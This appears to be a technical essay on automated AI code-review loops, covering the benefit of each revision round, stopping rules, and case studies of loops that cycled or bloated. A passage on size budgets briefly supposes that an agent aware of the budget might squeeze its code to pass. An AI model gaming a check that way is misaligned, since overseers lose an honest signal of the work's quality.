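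One reasonable counterargument is that some extra code does little harm as long as it works. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three tasks from real Python projects. On the later tasks, an agent started either from its own earlier changes or from the developers' versions. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own code, but the drop came mainly from code that already failed earlier tests. When their own code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, agents did about as well as they did on the developers' code.

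On that evidence, accepting some growth in exchange for fewer bugs can be worthwhile. However, Pan and colleagues followed each project for only three tasks, no review loop had inflated the code beforehand, and the next maintainer was always an agent. A person who has to understand a 300-line timeout change before editing it may not accept that tradeoff.

### When another round is likely to pay

Whether another round of revision helps depends mostly on the quality of the current draft. If a round repairs a fraction r of the incorrect programs and breaks a fraction d of the correct ones, it improves the average only while the share of correct programs is below r / (r + d). The small models' loops would settle at that level.

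When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, r was 79% and d was 6%, which puts the limit at about 93%. The drafts started at 71.6%, so there was plenty to gain. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, r was 30% and d was 12%. The limit was then about 71%, and the drafts were already at 91.4%. (Claude had only ten faulty drafts, so this limit is very rough.)

The same calculation shows why a second round gains less than the first. After Claude's review, 89.7% of GPT-5.5's programs were correct. Another round at the same rates would add less than 3 percentage points, compared with 18 for the first. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining bugs are the ones Claude missed. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) warns that with further rounds, quality can peak and then steadily decline.

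Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, found that gains shrank from round to round on 55 real GitHub issues. With Claude Sonnet, the best share of tests passed so far rose by an average of 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 in three successive rounds. Some of that decline is expected, because solved issues can't improve further and the unsolved ones are harder. Few rounds made a program worse, perhaps because the loop stopped changing a program once it passed.

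Bigger jobs leave more to repair. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), agents built whole applications from scratch, and a third round of testing and repair was often still useful, but it was also risky. In one messaging application, the third round fixed profile editing but broke user search and message sending, and the score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

Whether a small gain is worth having depends on how much harm a failure would do. Claude's reviews cost about $1.40 for each additional correct GPT-5.5 program, which is very little if the bug would have caused a refund to be paid twice. For a prototype, the time spent reading the extra code matters more than the review fee, and it can easily outweigh the benefit of fixing the bug.

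Another round of review is also more worthwhile if it brings new evidence. The best evidence is a test that fails because the code is wrong. The next best is a different reviewer's findings, provided the reviewer is about as capable as the writer and something checks the findings before the agent acts on them. Asking the same model again with the same prompt is much less useful, because it is likely to miss the same problems and raise the same false alarms.

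The first round on the timeout change is clearly worth running, since it finds the wrong unit. Once the slow-server test passes, whether another round is worthwhile depends on where the site uses `fetchRate`. If the checkout page charges customers at that rate, a different model's review is worth a few cents. If the site only shows approximate prices to people browsing, the developer can probably merge the change.

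## Deciding when to stop

One pull request to Claude Code went through more than 50 rounds of review in one night, according to InfoQ and paddo, which draw on the team's own account. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Human review is much slower. *From Static to Dynamic* cites a study of projects that use the review tool Gerrit, where nearly half of all changes went through more than one round. Review took 0.33 days for changes with one round, 5.3 days for two to six rounds, and 31.3 days for more than six. A month's delay gives people time to ask whether a change is worth the trouble, which they are unlikely to do when a loop runs unattended overnight.

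### Repeating until a review has no findings

The obvious stopping rule is to repeat until the reviewer has nothing to report. Suppose the code is already sound, but each review still has a chance p of producing a finding. The loop always has a first review. It needs a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. Counting the final, silent review as a round, the expected number of rounds is

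1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)

The chance of needing more than 50 rounds is p⁵⁰.

| Chance of a finding in each review | Where the number comes from | Average rounds | Chance of more than 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | False rejections of short programs by Farrag's six models | 1.06 | Practically zero |
| 0.26 | Five such reviewers, since 1 − 0.941⁵ = 0.26 | 1.36 | Practically zero |
| 0.71 | Copilot's reviews of pull requests of every kind | 3.4 | About 1 in 27 million |
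| 0.90 | Invented | 10 | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | Invented | 50 | 36% |

False verdicts at the rate seen on short programs can't by themselves explain fifty rounds, even with five reviewers. Something must keep p close to 1. A reviewer with open-ended criteria can suggest an improvement to almost any code, and repairs add new code to criticise. Both are more likely causes than a long run of bad luck. The Claude Code reviewer also examined older code, which gave it plenty more to criticise.

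A change may also become harder to get through review as it grows. Suppose a pull request contains 40 short functions, each with an independent 5.9% chance of a false finding. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.941⁴⁰, or 0.91, and the loop lasts 11 rounds on average. This is a crude model because real reviewers don't judge each function separately.

One extreme case is also weak evidence about the typical loop. If p, the chance that a round leads to another, were 0.9, about one loop in 200 would run past 50 rounds, and a team that runs thousands of loops would see such loops regularly.

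The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but a model usually gives the same code the same verdict. If the coding agent declines a false finding and leaves the code unchanged, the next review will probably repeat it, and one mistake could keep the loop going forever. If the agent edits the code, the next review covers different code and may reach a different verdict. The two cases can be distinguished in the log by whether fifty reviews produced the same finding each time or fifty different ones.

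A review that finds no problems is also weaker evidence of a correct change than it seems. At the error rates Shen and colleagues measured on Django changes, about 12% of the changes that pass a single review would still be wrong.

How soon a reviewer stops commenting depends on the model as well as the code. joshtronic (2026) saw a reviewer's approval rate drop by about half, apparently after a change of model. By the formula above, halving the chance of a review with no comments doubles the expected number of rounds, even if the code is no worse. The same model can also vary from run to run, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, as conikeec points out in *The Reflective Gap*.

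Requiring several silent reviews in a row can make a loop run much longer. A reviewer like Copilot, which makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, would need an average of 56 reviews to be silent three times in a row. *Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) sensibly asks for only one "ok" from the reviewer and allows at most five rounds. For tests that fail only sometimes, it requires three full passes in a row, which makes sense because a flaky test can pass by luck.

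### Loops that cannot settle

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a loop that made matters worse as it ran. The company, which sells security software, had a coding agent build a safer way for users to change their email address. Users had to enter their password and then confirm the change through a message to the old address. The agent built this correctly but left in place an older route that still accepted a new address without confirmation.

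The first review reported this bypass as its only blocking finding. The agent changed the code to reject every request on the old route that contained an email address. This broke other parts of the program, which routinely sent back the whole user record. In the second round the agent repaired the breakage, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. After three rounds and about half an hour, the loop hit its limit with 37 findings, seven of them blocking, and the bypass still open.

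The reviewers agreed on the flaw but worded the remedy differently. One wanted the old route to "reject" an email address, another to "strip" it from the request, and another to "ignore" it. Contrast Security blames these differences, because the agent received the demands as separate items in a flat list. That can't be the whole explanation, since stripping and ignoring the address have nearly the same effect, and either would probably have closed the bypass without breaking anything. The company also thinks the agent struggled to keep two functions consistent while editing one file at a time, which may have been the bigger problem. This was a single run, and most of the company's other runs ended cleanly.

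A loop could avoid the disagreement by merging duplicate findings and settling on one remedy before the agent sees them. A GitHub issue about the looper project proposes going further and writing down the security policy before the review starts, because reviewers otherwise apply different unstated policies in each round. For the email change, a one-line policy would have been enough: the old route drops any email address it receives and saves the rest.

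Sometimes the task itself is contradictory. Bondarchuk, in *I Let Agents Write My Code*, describes a specification whose sections on behaviour and architecture disagreed about where a piece of logic belonged. The agent followed the section on behaviour, and the reviewer objected that this violated the architecture. When the agent moved the logic, the reviewer objected that the required behaviour was missing, so the agent moved it back. This went on for four rounds before Bondarchuk noticed. Gemini had also reversed its own edits when fixing contest programs, but it had misread the code, whereas all of this reviewer's objections were correct.

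Bondarchuk's loop also had an arbiter, a separate model that decided whether to send the work back. Its instructions were to be thorough, so it returned the change for any comment, even one about a preferred variable name or a missing blank line. A task that should have taken one pass took four, at eight to ten minutes each. The last diff differed from the first by one renamed variable and one blank line, so a team that only tracked diff size would not have noticed the problem.

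A review loop can run long even without false findings or nits. In *POSTMORTUM*, abstractryan describes thirty rounds in which every finding was real. A Codex agent was writing code for Milhouse, an open-source project, to merge expiring records without losing any if the machine crashed. One review found that a step marked "delivered" went back to "pending" after a crash. Each fix changed the most intricate code in the pull request, so the next review had new lines to examine.

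After two weeks and about $200, somebody asked whether anything used the code. Nothing in the running product did, and the release check that the agent was trying to pass didn't require it. The team ended the loop by moving the code out of that release.

### What each stopping rule misses

The table applies six other stopping rules to these four loops. The entries are judgments based on what the developers reported, since nobody reran the loops with different rules.

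| Stopping rule | Disputed remedy | Contradictory specification | Endless nits | Real bugs in unused code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of three rounds | Stops it, with the bypass open | Stops it one round sooner | Stops it one round sooner | Stops it 27 rounds sooner |
| Severity threshold | No help | Probably no help | Stops it after one round | Little help |
| Size budget | Unclear | Probably no help | No help | Probably stops it early |
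| Detection of repeated edits | Perhaps | Stops it when the first version returns | No help | No help |
| Record of declined findings | No help | No help | Helps if the agent declines the nits | No help |
| A person's decision | Could settle the remedy | Ended it | Could end it at any point | Ended it after 30 rounds |

A *round limit* is the easiest rule to enforce, and it guarantees that the loop ends. *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, by nickpclarke, stops after three rounds, the same limit the Claude Code team uses, and then hands the pull request to a person. Neither source gives evidence for that number. The best argument for a low limit is that most of the gain from repair comes early, as Arimbur found when models retried programs after failed tests. But a change can still grow within the limit. In the earlier example with 0.8 new findings per fix, the first three rounds add about half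 of the extra lines that an unlimited loop would add.

A limit stops the loop whether or not the code is ready to merge. Contrast Security points out that a loop that ran out of rounds looks the same from outside as one that finished. If the software merges the change either way, the email bypass goes live. paddo has no limit, and one pull request kept yielding refund bugs, many of them real. It would have been reasonable to stop that loop after three rounds, but not to merge the result. The software should record why the loop stopped and leave the pull request open if the loop reached its limit.

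Limits can also hide how serious the remaining findings are. In looper, each reviewer may request changes only a certain number of times, after which everything it reports becomes an ordinary comment. The issue's author complains that a security hole then looks the same as a remark about style. A limit on rounds or requests should not change the severity labels.

How the rounds are counted also matters. Zarar keeps the counters in an ordinary script, so the loop doesn't rely on a model to track how many rounds have passed or whether another is allowed. nickpclarke's loop takes reviews from three bots but sends at most one repair request per commit. Otherwise, a single push could start three overlapping sets of repairs, which would count as three rounds toward the limit.

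A *severity threshold* ends the loop once no serious findings remain. Bondarchuk told the arbiter to send work back only for findings of critical or high severity and to list the nits in the pull request description. The number of rounds fell immediately, although Bondarchuk gives no figures. Ryan Lopopolo's team, whose code gets no human review before the merge, made a similar change after its coding agent gave in to the reviewer too readily and the loop failed to settle. According to cussid-huaz's *Dual-Agent PR Loop*, the team told the reviewer to lean towards merging and to leave out problems that didn't block shipping, and it allowed the coding agent to push back.

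The threshold depends on the reviewer's labels, so a nit marked "critical" keeps the loop going and a bug marked "low" gets through. It would also have done little for Milhouse. Severity labels describe how bad a bug would be if somebody used the code, so the findings there were serious by any ordinary measure even though nobody was using it.

None of these developers used a *size budget*, so its value is largely guesswork. A team might stop the loop once the code, excluding tests, has doubled in size since the tests first passed. The timeout change would reach that limit at 24 lines, enough for the unit correction and the guard on `limit` but not for a general module that validates settings. The rule misses harmful edits that add no lines, such as the change from `l - k + 1` to `l - k` that Gemini kept making and undoing. It will also interrupt some repairs that need the extra lines. An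 agent that knows the budget might squeeze its code into fewer lines, so it is better to leave the budget out of the agent's prompt.

*Detecting repeated edits* is cheap if the code returns to exactly the same state. Git can print an identifier for the complete contents of a version:

```
git rev-parse HEAD^{tree}
```

If the identifier matches one from an earlier round, the loop is cycling. But changing a single comment produces a different identifier, so this check can miss a cycle. Bondarchuk's more flexible detector uses a model that reads all the findings and diffs so far after each review, starting with the second, and judges whether the loop is making progress or cycling. In the case of the contradictory specification, it reported that the reviewer was alternating between two objections and named the two sections that probably contradicted each other. Bondarchuk corrected the specification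 in two minutes, and the next attempt went through without problems.

The detector adds one more model call per round, and like any model it can be wrong. It may also fail to flag a loop like Milhouse's, which produced new code and fixed a real bug every time. Contrast Security proposes a simpler rule, that a person should take over if a finding comes up in two consecutive rounds or the number of blocking findings doesn't fall. In its own run, that number rose from one to seven between the first and second reviews, so the rule would have stopped the loop a round before the limit.

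That rule can be oversensitive. If a first review finds one serious bug and the second finds a different one, the count hasn't fallen, so the software would call a person even though the loop may be working well. Duplicate findings can also distort the count. Four reviewers reported the same bypass, so the seven blocking findings probably described fewer than seven problems.

A *record of declined findings* keeps reviewers from raising them again. GitHub's *Multi-agent review loop*, a report about a project called ralphex, describes reviewers with no memory of earlier rounds. They kept reporting the same patterns in code that predated the change, such as using local time where universal time might be safer, and Claude had to dismiss each one every round.

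Posting the reason as a reply under the comment may not get it into the next review. According to Anthropic's documentation, its hosted reviewer does not respond to replies to its findings. When reviews run on every push, the next review closes the discussion if the code has been fixed.

*From Static to Dynamic* labels each defect as new, open, resolved or reopened. A loop could use the same labels and add "declined", with a reason and a condition for looking again:

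| Finding | State | Reason | Look again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the wrong unit | Resolved | The slow-server test passes | The test fails |
| `limit` could be negative | Declined | Every caller uses the default | A caller sets `limit` |

The software should keep this table itself. The models in that benchmark did worse as the number of rounds increased, partly because they forgot earlier defects, so the reviewer can't be relied on to reconstruct the history from a long discussion. The last column is there because if the agent wrongly declines a bug, the record will cause every later review to leave it out. The record also doesn't prevent new findings.

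*A person's decision* can end any of these loops, and it is the only rule in the table that lets someone question the task itself. More tests would not have revealed that Milhouse didn't need the code yet. The drawback is the time it takes. Wang explains that the Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author, and tracks how long each pull request waits for somebody. Consulting a person after every round would defeat that purpose. A person consulted only after thirty rounds has a lot of code to read and may be reluctant to throw away work that has already cost $200.

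### Google's standard for human reviewers

Google's guide tells human reviewers to favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). Slab's copy of the guide calls this the senior principle among its guidelines. Reviewers may still reject a feature they don't want. They can also make optional comments, but should mark these "Nit:" or otherwise show that the author need not act on them in that change (george24601, 2019, *The Standard of Code Review*).

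Google archived the guide's public repository in November 2025. gu-log (2026) compares the guide to an old engineering handbook that is still sound, which seems right. The guide's main advantage for a review loop is that the reviewer compares the change with the project's existing code, which is a question it can answer. If the reviewer is instead asked whether anything could be better, it has no fixed point of comparison and can raise its demands every time the agent meets them.

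The first version of the timeout change fails this standard, because showing an old rate nearly all the time is arguably worse than hanging when the server is down. With the limit at 5000 and a test for a slow server, the change is a clear improvement. The reviewer should approve it, even though `limit` still has no guard.

It helps to ask the same question about each repair. If an agent adds 40 lines to guard against a value that no caller passes, the code gets longer but the site doesn't get better, even if the pull request as a whole is still an improvement. Google's guide warns that code often deteriorates through many small declines, and a loop that approves every harmless-looking repair can produce several in one evening.

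A model may apply the standard badly, because "definitely improves" is a matter of judgment. The reviewers Shen and colleagues tested already accepted more than half of the wrong changes, and telling such reviewers to lean towards approval might make them accept more. One remedy is to list in advance what the change must do and demand evidence for each item. AI Tinkerers' *What if loops are the problem?* presents Loopbreaker, a tool built this way. Its developer made the original version after a review that still turned up reasons not to ship after thirteen passes. The tool freezes the required behaviours for each task and attaches the evidence to them. It also treats passing review and being ready to ship as separate questions.

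For the timeout change, the list might require the site to return the server's rate when it arrives in time, show the last known rate after five seconds, and pass other errors to the caller. A test can check each requirement. But a frozen list misses whatever its author forgot, which could include the checkout page. A reviewer that finds such an omission should ask a person to change the list, and the agent should wait for the answer.

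### Combining the rules

Since each rule misses something, a loop can use several and stop at whichever applies first. The software might do the following after each review:

```
Merge duplicate findings. Remove those already declined,
unless the reason for declining them no longer holds.

No blocking findings left, required tests pass   -> stop: "done"
Code identical to an earlier version             -> stop: "cycling"
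Same blocking finding again after a repair       -> stop: "stuck"
Blocking findings not falling after two repairs  -> stop: "not converging"
Program code doubled since tests first passed    -> stop: "too large"
Three rounds of repair completed                 -> stop: "limit"
Otherwise                                        -> repair blocking findings
```

The numbers are guesses that a team should adjust to its own projects. Waiting for two repairs before comparing the counts lets the loop find a second, unrelated bug without calling in a person. A security team might prefer Contrast Security's stricter version.

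Only a result of "done" should allow a merge without further discussion, and only if the team permits automatic merges. For every other result, the software can leave the pull request open and send a person the reason it stopped, the unresolved findings and the size of the diff before and after the repairs. The person may find that the specification contradicts itself or that nothing uses the code. If only the early repairs were good, the simplest solution may be to merge an earlier commit.
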